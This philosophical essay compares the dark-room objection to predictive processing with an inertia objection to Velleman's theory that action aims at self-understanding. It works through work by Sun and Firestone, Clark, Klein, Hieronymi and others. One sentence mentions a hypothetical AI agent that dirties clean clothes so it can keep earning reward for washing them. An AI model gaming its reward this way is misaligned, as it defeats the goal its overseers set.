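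Seth and colleagues' appeal to the reward for information is a stronger reply than their appeal to the long horizon, because the reward counts in favour of a plan even if the agent never uses what it learns. This helps explain one of Sun and Firestone's examples, a terminally ill patient who finally goes on an exciting trip. She has little time left to benefit from better predictions, but the trip would still teach her something. The reward doesn't help explain why people replay a favourite song or reread a poem they love, since they learn little that is new. And an agent motivated only by curiosity could return to the dark room once it had learned all it could.

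People seem to like moderate novelty. In the discussion below his blog post, Clark describes experiments by Kidd and colleagues on infants of seven and eight months. The infants were most likely to look away from a sequence of events when it was very predictable or very unpredictable. Clark suggests that evolution and learning give people policies that favour exploration. The simplest such policy would make a state less valuable the longer one stays in it, which amounts to predicting that one will leave it. The infants' behaviour counts against a simple attraction to dark rooms, but it doesn't show that they were reducing their long-term prediction error, because they may just have enjoyed moderate novelty.

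This makes curiosity a partial solution to the positive problem. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, though they regard such behaviour as rare. Sun and Firestone reply that people also play music, help strangers and have children, and that a theory of the whole mind can't treat these things as marginal.

### The Homeostatic Room

Van de Cruys and colleagues rely mainly on the optimism bias that active-inference theorists build into an agent's model. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, which is why people look for food. Other optimistic expectations are more flexible. Patients who confidently expect relief from a placebo feel less pain, and the effect varies when experimenters change the patients' confidence.

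Sun and Firestone respond by adding a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to the room, which they then call the "Homeostatic Room". All the body's expectations come true there, so it ought to be ideal for an agent that minimises surprise, yet they doubt that anyone would stay.

A defender can say that people also expect to see their friends and go on hikes. These expectations would get them out of the Homeostatic Room, at least at first. But according to Van de Cruys and colleagues, a child who expects to be brilliant at maths and finds that she isn't will lower her expectations. By the same reasoning, someone who spent long enough in the Homeostatic Room should gradually stop expecting to see her friends, and then be content. If people would instead go on missing their friends, the expectation of company must be more like the expectation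 of glucose. Friston has proposed, with Micah Allen, that the brain has a built-in expectation of not being alone.

Sun and Firestone also argue that nobody can say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants, which raises the question of whether predictions can replace desires. Junker and colleagues describe the dark room as the main intuition behind the view that predictions can't. But replacing predictions with rewards wouldn't solve the problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers a hypothetical AI agent that earns internal rewards by washing dirty clothes. It might deliberately soil clean clothes so it could keep washing them, which would be its version of the dark room.

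### Explaining anything at all

The triviality problem becomes serious once theorists can add a built-in expectation for each thing people do. Sun and Firestone compare it to a dispute over behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain human behaviour by reinforcement, roughly the rewards that strengthen it. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when alone and that children imitate the sounds of cars, usually without any reward. Skinner explained this by saying that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or trivially true, because one could say the same about anything a person does.

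Sun and Firestone worry that self-prediction has the same defect. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger there, perhaps they dance because they predict they won't stay still. A theory that allowed such explanations would be compatible with any behaviour.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that ordinary explanations are often circular too, as when we say that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably. They argue that predictive processing can go further because it explains how people acquire goals and when they give them up. They also call their account highly testable, because once we specify an organism's body, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does should follow from its attempt to minimise long-term prediction error. Even so, the organism might not get what it expects. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*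 (2025) points out that minimising free energy across time scales is not sufficient for an agent to fulfil its preferences.

Seth and colleagues defend the theory differently. They describe the free energy principle as a framework whose value lies in the testable models it leads to, such as models of eye movements. Sun and Firestone answer that reinforcement wasn't a testable hypothesis either, but that the claim that it explains everything about us could be tested and turned out to be false.

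I think the difference lies in the evidence. The explanation "she left because she predicted that she would leave" is empty if her leaving is the only sign that she predicted it.

Explaining behavior by a prediction has content if researchers can find evidence of the prediction apart from the behavior itself. Experimenters can change a patient's confidence in a placebo and see whether the pain changes, and biologists can keep bacteria in the dark and check whether their circadian clocks still run. Neither reply to Sun and Firestone offers comparable evidence that people expect not to linger in dark rooms.

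Sims is less worried about triviality. He notes that the core of natural selection also looks true by definition, but biologists still use the theory to discover causes. The free energy principle might resemble the physicist's frictionless plane, which is strictly false but useful for building models.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter about the exchange, asks for more than usefulness, because capturing a phenomenon mathematically doesn't show that one has found the mechanism behind it. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that your prediction was wrong, your brain will need many more guesses. If the signal carries the full difference between the prediction and the elephant, it takes as much capacity as a description of the elephant would. Klein accepts that prediction is sometimes worth the resources it uses,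 for example in controlling fast movements. But brains have limited space, energy and time, so theorists need to show that prediction is also worth those resources in motivation.

### A spider that stays at home

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, gives the objection a more biological form with the example of the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all its life in a den, ambushing passing prey. To mate, the male has to go out and face many uncertainties, since no female will come to him. Staying in the den would spare him surprises, but he would never have offspring.

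The spider's den is a natural Homeostatic Room, because it has everything he needs to stay alive. Seth answers the dark-room objection by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same.

A defender could say that evolution has given the male an expectation of leaving, so that staying would surprise him. Godfrey-Smith's other example is harder to explain this way. Many corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and they succeed only if others of their species do so at the same time. A coral never finds out whether it spawned at the right moment, so good timing can't make its later sensations more predictable. A defender could also say that the coral expects to spawn at a certain cue and fulfils this expectation, but the cue is the right one because of the offspring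 that result, which the coral never senses.

Godfrey-Smith considers whether the population could register the outcome instead, since genes for good timing become more common. He thinks "prediction" would then be only a metaphor and would place no constraint on what individuals do. Natural selection sometimes favours steady reproductive success over variable success, but it can also favour a risky strategy if its best outcomes are good enough. This weakens Sims's proposal that evolution supplies the expectations that get agents out of dark rooms. Evolution may well supply them, but it does so because they lead to offspring, whether or not they make an animal's life more predictable.

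In *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, Walters (2025) defends predictive processing by arguing that people have a more general expectation that the world will change, so they don't expect the dark to last. She rejects another explanation, which Velleman's readers might find natural, that someone in a dark room can predict everything but understands nothing. In her view, understanding serves prediction and doesn't compete with it.

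To support this, Walters imagines a room in which a person deals with the real world and all her predictions come true without effort. The person seems to understand her surroundings as well as anyone could, yet Walters finds the situation unsettling. She concludes that no such room is possible, because someone who expects the unexpected can have that expectation fulfilled only when another one fails. But this assumes that the person goes on expecting the unexpected. Just as every hour in a dark room is evidence that the dark will last, every hour without a surprise is evidence against expecting one.

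In his 2026 book, Hohwy endorses several published replies, including those to Sun and Firestone. One could build a further reply from his description of humans as "agents of volatility", who occupy and exploit an environment that changes abruptly. Such agents would find a long period without change improbable, but they too would need a reason to keep expecting change after months in an unchanging room.

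Hohwy also argues that the fundamental outcome of action is reduced uncertainty, and that utility emerges from this. The male funnel-web spider is a difficult case for that claim because it gives up a fairly certain future for a very uncertain one when it leaves home. Hohwy could answer that the spider has to leave to resolve some uncertainties, such as where the females are. But the spider could have stayed home without knowing where they were, so Hohwy would still have to explain why that uncertainty matters more to it than all the new ones it will meet outside.

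## Making sense to oneself by doing little

Velleman's theory faces the inertia objection, which is much like the dark-room objection. If to act is to aim at making sense to oneself, the safest way to succeed seems to be to do very little. A woman who eats the same breakfast, walks the same route to work and goes to bed at ten can nearly always say what she is doing and why. If she left her job at fifty to keep bees, or fell for a man she had always disliked, she would often be unable to explain herself. If she stayed in bed, she would have hardly anything to explain. So the aim seems to favour a narrow routine, or no action at all, over much of what people value in their lives.

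The objection as stated is a reconstruction, since no critic seems to have put it in quite these terms. Allan Hazlett comes close in his review of *How We Get Along* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, where he argues that Velleman's theory builds a pressure against change into practical reason. If people can't make honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles, on Velleman's view they shouldn't give those roles up. Hazlett thinks the theory would also seem to imply that a committed racist shouldn't share a drinking fountain with people she despises if she couldn't make sense of herself doing so. He isn't sure whether this counts against the theory, and his point is about people who never change rather than people who never act.

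The 1992 review of *Practical Reflection* addresses a different question, whether a self-fulfilling expectation can be knowledge, but it quotes a remark of Velleman's that makes the inertia objection tempting. Someone wondering what she will have for lunch can give any answer, because "you'll have whatever you say". If any expectation will do so long as it comes true, she might as well expect the usual sandwich every day, or no lunch at all.

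### Ways of counting

Whether the aim favours a dull life depends on what an agent is supposed to achieve. Katsafanas takes Velleman's argument to show that agents have reason to act in ways that promote knowledge of what they are doing. Agents can promote that knowledge in several ways, which don't all lead to the same kind of life. The table gives invented figures for three men over a month.

| | Things he does | Things he understands | Things that baffle him | Share he understands |
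|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert man | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Man of routine | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Adventurous man | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |

If the aim is to understand as many of one's acts as possible, the adventurous man does best, though he would do even better by tapping the table all day, since he would understand every tap. If the aim is to understand as large a share of one's acts as possible, the man of routine does best. If the aim is never to do anything one doesn't understand, the man of routine and the inert man both succeed, while the adventurous man does four things he doesn't understand.

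Velleman rejects the first of these aims in his exchange with the philosopher Philip Clark. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Clark asks whether Velleman has shown that all agents share a motive, and isn't concerned with inertia. Velleman needs a shared motive because he accepts Bernard Williams's view that nothing can be a reason for someone unless it engages a motive she has, or one she could reach from her present motives by sound deliberation. Most motives vary from person to person, so most reasons will too. But if every agent must have a particular motive, some reasons could hold for everyone.

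Clark describes himself making shrimp Alfredo and sighing as he cooks. He is trying to cook in a way he can understand, but he may not notice the sighs. So his aim, he says, is to understand his behaviour when it comes to shrimp Alfredo, and someone who has never heard of the dish could be an agent without having that aim. Perhaps each action has its own aim like this, and no single aim is common to them all.

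Velleman agrees that a rational agent doesn't do as many intelligible things as he can, just as a rational believer doesn't accumulate as many truths as he can. The agent aims to do something *only if* it makes sense, and he must also have some motive for doing it. But Velleman insists that this aim is general. Before Clark decided on shrimp, he was aiming to cook whichever dish made more sense, and an aim that appeared only after he chose shrimp couldn't have helped him choose it. This is a good reply, because anyone who accepts Clark's version needs another explanation of how people choose between alternatives.

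### An aim that nobody can break by lying still

Velleman's answer deals with the man who taps the table, but it seems to help the man who stays in bed. An aim to do things only if they make sense has the form

for every action x: do x only if x makes sense

and one can violate it only by doing something. The inert man has never violated it, just as a man without a car has never parked illegally. Velleman states the consequence himself: an agent can satisfy the aim by doing what he understands or by *not* doing what he doesn't understand. He contrasts this with searching. Someone who hasn't started looking for his keys may have no aim of finding them, so he isn't satisfying that aim by staying in his chair. But as soon as he wonders whether to do something, he already aims to do it only if it makes sense, and he can satisfy that aim by leaving it undone.

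So the aim can't move anyone to act by itself, though one could devise an aim that would. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* imagines someone who has nothing in particular to find but wants there to be something that he finds. He might pick the world's largest frying pan and go looking for it, much as people go geocaching. Similarly, an agent who wanted there to be intelligible acts of his own could pick one and perform it. That would give him a motive to get up, but not to do anything more worthwhile than tapping the table.

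Katsafanas's own theory contains a more promising candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, he thinks drives produce our actions and keep giving us new things to want. For example, a keen shopper buys a trinket at a craft fair, loses interest in it, and soon wants a discounted coat. Katsafanas argues that drives of this kind aim at encountering and overcoming resistance, and that anyone who fully approves of what she does is committed to seeking challenges. Nobody could satisfy that aim by lying in bed or following a routine that has become easy.

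This avoids inertia by making the push to act part of the aim, but the resulting claim about action is hard to believe. Hazlett objects that when he is hungry and bites into a bagel, he isn't also trying to do something that makes psychological sense. It seems even less likely that he is looking for a challenge.

### Why a person with wants gets up

Velleman instead relies on agents' existing motives to explain why they act at all. He describes action as activity that reason regulates, and says that other forces must start the activity before reason can regulate it. In a passage that Clark quotes, he compares self-understanding to efficiency, which nobody can pursue on its own. A driver wants to get to Leeds and also wants to get there efficiently, so it would be silly to tell her that she would use the least petrol by leaving the car in the garage. Similarly, an agent wants breakfast and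 also wants to get it in a way that makes sense.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman later pictured practical reason as sitting in the passenger seat. In this picture, people are on autopilot most of the time, and reason intervenes only when they lose track of what is going on. The encyclopedia notes that this weakens the connection between an action and its supposed aim. But it fits the comparison with efficiency, because a passenger can object to wrong turns without being the one who wanted to go out.

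Velleman could also reply that inaction makes sense to someone only if their motives would explain it. Once a woman has asked herself whether to get up, staying in bed is also something she would be doing, so it has to make sense to her too. If she is hungry and a friend is waiting for her at the station, she would find it very strange to still be lying there.

I think this answers the extreme form of the objection, that the aim would keep everyone in bed. A milder form survives, because Velleman also says that agents choose whichever option makes *more* sense. Suppose a man is choosing between spending Saturday morning at his usual café and phoning a brother he hasn't spoken to for six years, and he wants to do both. He understands why he wants to go to the café, but his wish to call is mixed up with guilt, curiosity and some leftover anger. The theory favours the café because his motive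 for going there is simple, not because he goes there often, since even a first phone call can be intelligible. An agent who always chose what made more sense would tend to avoid acting on motives he only half understood, and those may be the ones most worth acting on.

### The lazy novelist

In *Acting*, the opening chapter of *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) sets out to explain how rational agency works before asking how it could lead to anything like morality. He discusses a person whose laziness gets in the way of her ambitions, and argues that she could make her life simpler, and so easier to understand, by getting rid of the laziness.

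For instance, a woman wants to write a novel but rarely feels like making the effort. Most evenings she lies on the sofa and wonders why she isn't writing. When she does write, she wonders how long it will last. If she stopped being lazy, her ambition would explain how she spends her evenings, and she would no longer be puzzled. On this argument, the aim of self-understanding supports effort.

But she could also remove the conflict by giving up the novel. Her laziness would then explain her evenings just as well. The philosopher Clea Rees makes this point in a note to a 2013 paper on Velleman's book. She says that Velleman's argument assumes either that the woman can't abandon her ambitions or that she would make less sense to herself if she did. Rees doubts that overcoming a vice will always make more sense than the alternatives, but doesn't pursue the matter. Her note comes closer than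 anything else in print to the inertia objection, because wanting less may be the easier way to a simple life.

Velleman might answer that ambitions are often central to how people understand themselves. If the woman has thought of herself as a writer since she was twelve, giving up the novel would leave her with a lot to explain, perhaps more than becoming more energetic would. That may be true of her, but it is less likely to be true of someone who got the idea of writing a novel last spring. The theory implies that this person should drop it.

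Reform might make the woman's life simpler in the end, but that doesn't settle what she should do tonight. She is still lazy, and if her laziness is stronger than her ambition, another evening on the sofa makes more sense than an evening's work. So Velleman's account seems to imply that she has most reason to be lazy now. Even philosophers who think that all reasons depend on what a person wants can object that she values the novel more than the rest and isn't doing the work it requires. Velleman recognises that a person can be in what he calls a "rational dead end", where her character is such that it wouldn't make sense for her to make the effort that would change it.

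Velleman can partly avoid this problem, because people can change themselves by thinking of themselves differently. He accepts that someone might believe she is brave in order to steel her nerves. The woman could start to think of herself as someone who writes on Tuesdays, and then write on Tuesdays partly because that is what such a person does. Hazlett notes that Velleman allows for an initial period of pretence when people experiment with new ways of living.

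Velleman also explains how this can fail. People get used to believing things about themselves slightly before they are true and relying on them to become true, but sometimes they don't. If the woman's idea of herself as a writer gets too far ahead of her motives, she will be back on the sofa on Tuesday, suffering from weakness of will. She could also think of herself as someone who has never really had a book in her, and this too might come true. If both ideas would come true and leave her equally easy to understand, the aim of making sense of herself gives her no reason to prefer the first.

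### Acting out of character

If the aim of making sense of oneself favours staying as one is, people who deliberately act out of character are a problem for it. Rees argues that an agent may deliberately act in ways that fit neither her own conception of herself nor anyone else's. An accountant who has never missed a day's work might deliberately stay on the train past her stop one morning and get off at the coast. Neither she nor her colleagues can reconcile this with the sort of person she is, yet it is hard to deny that she *did* it, since nobody forced her and she wasn't in a daze.

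A defender of Velleman will say that she must have been bored, or that she wanted to see what it would be like. Either would make sense of the trip. This reply is reasonable in many such cases, but it makes intelligibility much easier to achieve. If a passing whim is enough to make an act intelligible, very little that people do on purpose will be unintelligible, and the aim will rarely favour routine over anything else. If an act has to fit the agent's settled character, the aim is a real constraint, but then it favours routine and has trouble explaining the accountant's case. Thornton's dilemma about surprise has much the same form.

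Rees's other argument, about morality, is that people with certain vices would make *less* sense, both to themselves and to others, if they reformed. A person may even become more intelligible by getting worse. The paper's abstract doesn't depend on any particular vice, but a miser shows how this could happen. For thirty years he has been stingy with everyone except one nephew, whom he gives generous presents. Neither he nor his family can understand why. He could make his life more coherent by cutting off the nephew or by becoming generous to everyone, but becoming generous would require him to change nearly all his habits.

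In *Acting*, Velleman says that rational agency doesn't mandate the patterns we call moral but induces them, gradually and contingently, through people reasoning together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this might happen because people who want to be easy to understand will tend to simplify the roles they give one another and remove arbitrary asymmetries between them. Over time this could lead a society towards treating people alike. It could also leave the miser exactly as he is, which Velleman can accept. It is harder for him to accept Rees's conclusion that the miser's case undermines his account of where norms come from. On that account a person's reasons depend on what makes sense for him, so the miser seems to have a reason to cut off his nephew.

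### Whether the agent has to care

If the theory does advise someone to stay on the sofa, she might ask why she should follow that advice. Enoch raises this question in his "shmagency" objection, arguing that an aim built into agency gives someone a reason only if she also has a reason to be an agent.

Velleman argues that anyone deliberating about whether to stop being an agent is still one. He had also already written that reasons for acting aren't reasons to become or remain an agent. They apply to a person only while she is an agent, and she can stop being one in a final exercise of agency, for example by taking drugs. This may answer Enoch, but it gives the inertia objection another basis. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* describes constitutive standards as measures of whether exercises of agency are good or bad as exercises of agency. Such a standard can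 be used to assess whatever someone does, but it doesn't determine how much she should do, or whether she should do anything.

Someone might reject the aim of making sense to herself and still be an agent. A utilitarian, for example, believes that only happiness gives anyone a reason to do anything. According to Velleman, she should deliberate in whatever way makes sense for a person like her. As Velleman said in 1989, it makes sense for a utilitarian to ignore considerations that have nothing to do with happiness. Whether an act is intelligible has, in itself, nothing to do with happiness. So if she deliberates as Velleman says she should, she will conclude that the aim of making sense to herself is arbitrary and gives her no reasons.

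This is a problem for Velleman, who suggested that the aim validates itself, in that an agent guided by it will come to endorse it. It also threatens his use of Williams's view about reasons. Philosophers who share that view usually add that a motive doesn't give someone reasons if she disowns it. An addict who hates her craving may have no reason to satisfy it, however strong it is. If the utilitarian disowns the aim of self-understanding in the same way, it is unclear how the aim could give her reasons.

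Silverstein's possible answer is that a constitutive norm's authority doesn't depend on its meeting its own standard or that of any further norm. This would protect the theory from the utilitarian's verdict, but it would seem to mean no longer trying to persuade her, and the novelist on her sofa might reasonably want to be persuaded. Neither woman is a counterexample to the claim that people *have* the aim. The utilitarian may go on making sense to herself every day while thinking it doesn't matter.

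### Beside the dark room

The inertia objection and the dark-room objection have the same structure, although the comparison is again a reconstruction. Both start from an aim that an agent could apparently achieve by letting very little happen. The replies to both explain why the agent acts by appealing to something that doesn't come from the aim. Friston's agent leaves the dark room because it expects a changing world, and it must keep expecting one after a long time in the dark. Velleman's agent leaves her bed because she is hungry or a friend is waiting.

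Velleman can appeal to hunger because his second-order drive was always meant to work on other motives, and he can leave the origin of hunger to biologists. But predictive processing, in its most ambitious form, is supposed to account for all motivation, so its defenders have to treat even hunger as an expectation.

Inertia is therefore a much smaller problem for Velleman's account of what action is than the dark room is for an ambitious theory of the mind. It is a bigger problem for his hope of finding reasons that hold for everyone. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* points out that all agents could share the motive of self-understanding even if what made sense for each of them always depended on desires they happened to have. The lazy novelist and a hard-working rival would then both aim to understand themselves but have no reasons in common.

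The two theories also disagree about what is wrong with an inert life. Suppose a woman has spent three years in Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, where her body has everything it needs and the door is unlocked. Every evening she is 99% sure she will wake up there the next day, so when she does, the surprisal is only 0.014 bits. But she misses her sister, who lives twenty minutes away, and can't explain why she doesn't visit. She predicts almost perfectly where she will wake up, but she fails by Velleman's standard every morning because what she does makes no sense in light of what she wants.

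A predictive-processing theorist could say that the person in the room also expects to see her sister, and that her total surprisal isn't low because this expectation has failed for three years. But the theorist then has to explain why the expectation hasn't faded in that time, whereas Velleman only has to say that she still misses her sister. If she stopped missing her sister and wanted nothing else outside the room, staying there would make perfect sense to her, and Velleman's theory would give her no reason to leave.

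## Whether predictions can do the work of desires

Someone can miss her sister while fully expecting not to see her. Philosophers who follow David Hume would say that she has a desire and a belief, and that explaining what people do takes both kinds of state. A thirsty man drinks water because he wants to quench his thirst and believes that water will quench it. The two states differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If there is no milk in the fridge, someone who believes there is some should change her mind, but someone who wants some should buy some.

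Many predictive-processing theorists hope to explain action with a single kind of state. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, Clark describes his desire for a glass of water as a prediction that he is drinking one now. Since he isn't, the prediction produces errors, which he eliminates by drinking. According to Junker and colleagues, Clark argued in 2020 that desires in general are predictions, which vary in form and in how far into the future they extend. Van de Cruys and colleagues likewise see "no essential difference" between desires and beliefs.

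If wants are themselves predictions, self-evidencing could supply an agent's ends, which Velleman's theory takes as given.

### Getting a drink or no longer expecting one

Sun and Firestone point out that Clark's thirsty man could also remove the prediction error by no longer predicting that he is drinking. That would often be easier than finding water, yet thirsty people look for water.

The usual answer appeals to precision, the confidence that a prediction or a piece of evidence carries. Suppose the man's hand is resting on the table, 40 cm from the glass, and his brain predicts that it is already at the glass. In simple cases, Bayesian inference gives an average of the predicted and sensed positions, weighted by their precision. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the evidence, the estimate is

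(0.9 × 40) + (0.1 × 0) = 36 cm

The prediction barely changes, and reflexes move the arm to match it. If the evidence has nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is only 4 cm, and the hand stays where it is. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that predictions about the body's own position are particularly suited to engaging the muscles. They also think an agent's model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise its predictions.

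Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. A prediction that works as a desire therefore can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence. If someone knocked the man's arm back by 10 cm as he reached, his estimate of its position would shift by only 1 cm. But people can monitor their movements and correct for such disturbances while still reaching.

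A defender could reply that the brain turns down only the signals from the muscles and joints, and that the man follows his hand by sight. This may be right, but it draws the distinction between belief and desire on a small scale, since one state tracks where his hand is while another represents where it should be and does not change to match what he sees.

### What changes when someone fasts

The hunger striker came up in the dark-room debate as an exception to "I drink when I'm thirsty". Klein uses such cases to make a more general objection, which Junker and colleagues set out. A thirsty woman's prediction that she drinks when thirsty has to resist evidence if it is to get her to the tap. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, or begins a religious fast, the prediction has to change. So the same prediction must be unrevisable to explain action and revisable to explain how people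 learn what is worth doing.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't provide the right kind of revision. As with hunger in the dark room, a long period without a drink would weaken the prediction, and the woman would look for water less the longer she went without. Klein thinks a model would need an enormous number of built-in conditions to distinguish the contaminated tap from the long thirst. A Humean can more simply say that the woman keeps her other beliefs and now prefers bottled drinks to tap water. Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief).

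Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than her expectation of food. This describes the strike well but doesn't explain what raised the precision of her political expectations. If days without food could raise it, a famine would have the same effect as a strike. If she raised it because she thinks the cause is worth going hungry for, the explanation relies on her valuing the cause. Junker and colleagues worry that an agent who adjusts precision to suit herself must already have purposes, so precision can't explain where purposes come from.

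### Predicting a bad night

Sun and Firestone raise a further difficulty, which they call the pessimistic prediction problem. Suppose a woman is going out tonight and, knowing herself, predicts that she will drink too much. She takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. On the Humean account, she does this because she believes that she will drink too much and wants not to. But if predictions bring about their own fulfilment, hers should lead her to drink too much, and her friends, who now predict it as well, should help bring it about, for example by buying her drinks.

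Sun and Firestone think the same goes for predictions about the wider world. Someone who expects a stock-market crash doesn't try to cause one, and someone who expects her candidate to lose doesn't canvass for the opponent. A defender can answer that these predictions don't engage the muscles because they aren't about the person's own body. But the expectation of a full stomach isn't about arm movements, and it is supposed to get people to the fridge. The defender then has to explain why that expectation moves the arms and the expectation of a crash doesn't. The obvious explanation is that people want to be fed and don't want a crash.

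Desires also determine which predictions count as optimistic. Sun and Firestone give the example of an ascetic, whose optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation rather than a feast with friends.

### The same night on Velleman's theory

Velleman also thinks expectations can cause their own fulfilment, so he seems to face the same problem, though applying it to him is a reconstruction. If the woman wants to make sense to herself and expects to drink too much, drinking too much would confirm her idea of what she is doing.

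Velleman's theory makes the effect much smaller. The drive towards self-understanding can only reinforce or oppose motives that she already has. One of these is her dread of the hangover, and asking her friends for help makes good sense given that dread. Her expectation might still push her slightly towards the bar, as Velleman's evidence that people act out unflattering ideas of themselves suggests. He would then predict that a woman who thinks of herself as a hopeless drinker drinks slightly more than one who likes wine just as much but doesn't see herself that way. This prediction is plausible and doesn't imply a runaway loop.

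He still has to distinguish her forecast from an intention, since on his view both are expectations about her own behaviour. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes them by the question a person answers in forming each. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose has considered evidence about whether she will, such as her opponent's serve, whereas one who decides to throw the match has considered reasons to lose. Both now expect to lose, but evidence, however strong, is not a decision. If neuroscientists with a chip in your brain convince you that they will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime, you still won't walk intentionally until you decide to.

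This fits the woman well, since she plans around her decision at the bar almost as if someone else were going to make it. Hieronymi regards this as an ordinary defect of agency, because someone without it can count on herself to decide well later.

Velleman can adopt part of this distinction, since he thinks that intentions are based on what would make an act intelligible. But the woman's fondness for wine and her history of late nights make another late night intelligible, and they are also her evidence that it will happen. Reasons for intending to act and reasons for predicting the act therefore overlap more on his theory than on Hieronymi's. He has to rely on her other motives, above all her wish to stay sober, to make asking for help more intelligible than giving in.

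A pessimistic forecast can also help make itself true by serving as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, while it will impress people. The woman could reason that she will be drunk by midnight anyway and order a double. Her forecast would then contribute to her drinking, but only because she already wanted the double.

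### Thinking ahead of the facts

Velleman allows a kind of wishful thinking, such as believing oneself brave in order to become less afraid. Tamar Schapiro objected that he then cannot explain what goes wrong in weakness of will, when someone ascribes to himself a motive he doesn't have. If it is fine to think oneself braver than one is, it is hard to see why ascribing a false motive to oneself is a failure.

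Velleman answers that it is a failure only when the facts "are no longer following" the thought. A man tells himself that he will speak up at the meeting, relying on that thought to get him to speak, and then sits in silence. Velleman agrees with Schapiro that the man might afterwards say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" Velleman doesn't recommend self-deception, because he thinks it is bad for autonomous agency and that an agent should form beliefs that will be true of him.

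By contrast, Metzinger holds in *The Problem of Mental Action* (2017) that starting any action involves a useful form of self-deception. The prediction that moves a hand to a cup is false until the hand gets there. He also thinks that all representations of goals are misrepresentations, because nothing in the physical world is valuable in itself. Organisms motivate themselves by "hallucinating goals", that is, representing some possible state as valuable whatever the circumstances.

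Velleman's and Metzinger's accounts are similar, but the expectations in them have different tenses. Velleman's agent expects "I'm going to speak up," which is about the future, so it was true all along if he speaks, and he has deceived himself only if he doesn't. In Metzinger's account, the brain predicts "My hand is at the cup," which is about the present. That prediction is false when the brain makes it, even if the hand arrives a moment later, so the agent has to be wrong in order to begin acting.

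Acting probably does not require this much error. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers the view that we perceive whatever our best hypothesis predicts. He calls it absurd to conclude that people act by hallucinating the goal state, and prefers an account on which an organism accurately represents both its problem and its progress. Metzinger might reply that the false prediction about the hand need not be conscious. That would make his account of movement easier to accept, but less like Velleman's, which concerns what people think they are doing. Metzinger's claim about value also does not require his claim about movement. A person could want a cup of tea without thinking that tea is valuable in all circumstances.

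### Separating the forecast from the motive

The easiest way out of the pessimistic prediction problem is to deny that the woman's conscious forecast is the prediction that moves her. Sun and Firestone reply that this would make people implausibly ignorant of their own predictions. Their reply seems too quick, because people are unaware of the predictions that supposedly move their arms, and Hieronymi gives separate reasons to think that a forecast can't take the place of a decision. But if an unconscious prediction that she will stay sober gets the woman to ask for help, that prediction persists despite her conviction that she won't, and it makes her try to stay sober. It is then hard to see how it differs from a desire to stay sober.

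Sun and Firestone also consider a disjunctive prediction, such as "I'll drink too much, or I'll prevent it". Either outcome would fulfil this prediction, so it can't explain why she tries not to drink too much.

A theorist could instead keep a single kind of prediction and give higher precision to the prediction that the woman will stay sober. But this precision can't be how likely she thinks the outcome is, because she would bet nine to one that she will drink too much. If precision were confidence in that ordinary sense, she would act on the prediction that she will drink. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that optimistic predictions start with more confidence than the evidence warrants, but this woman already has the evidence and still tries to stay sober.

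Junker and colleagues raise a related problem about choosing between equally attractive options, such as two dishes on a menu. If the two predictions are equally precise, the theory doesn't explain why someone orders one dish rather than the other. A theorist could say that the dish she orders must have had the more precise prediction, but this infers her preference from her choice. This reply also cannot explain how someone could act against her strongest desire. If she drinks too much, the prediction that she would do so must have been the stronger one all along, and it is difficult to describe her as weak-willed.

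Yon and colleagues conclude that cognitive scientists should distinguish states that track what is probable from states that track what is valuable. They point to people with drug addictions who expect no pleasure from a substance but feel strongly compelled to take it. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder likewise feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect.

### Predictive minds with desires

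Junker and colleagues argue that one version of predictive processing, the "preference" version, already has such states. Its agents choose plans by expected free energy. Computer models of this kind usually store what the agent believes about its surroundings separately from the outcomes it prefers. An agent that prefers seeing red can explore an entirely blue world, learn that it will see only blue, and still prefer red. Junker and colleagues therefore consider it a Humean creature.

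Some active-inference theorists insist that even these preferences are just beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution. A distribution works as a belief or as a desire depending on how the rest of the system uses it. It works as a desire if it sets the standard for choosing plans and doesn't change when the agent learns about the world.

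The preference version handles the night out easily. Suppose the woman has a 90% chance of drinking too much if she goes out as usual and a 20% chance if she asks her friends for help. She will know whether she has drunk too much, so ambiguity is zero and only risk matters. The table compares two sets of preferences, one in which she gives drinking too much a probability of 5% and one she has learned from her own record, in which she gives it 90%.

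| Plan | Risk if she prefers sobriety (nats) | Risk if she prefers what she usually does (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Go out as usual | 2.38 | 0 |
| Ask friends for help | 0.14 | 1.36 |

Under the rule for choosing plans given earlier, and with the same forecast in both cases, the woman who prefers sobriety has about a 90% chance of asking for help, while the woman whose preferences follow her record has about a 20% chance. The pessimistic prediction problem therefore returns if preferences adjust to experience as beliefs do.

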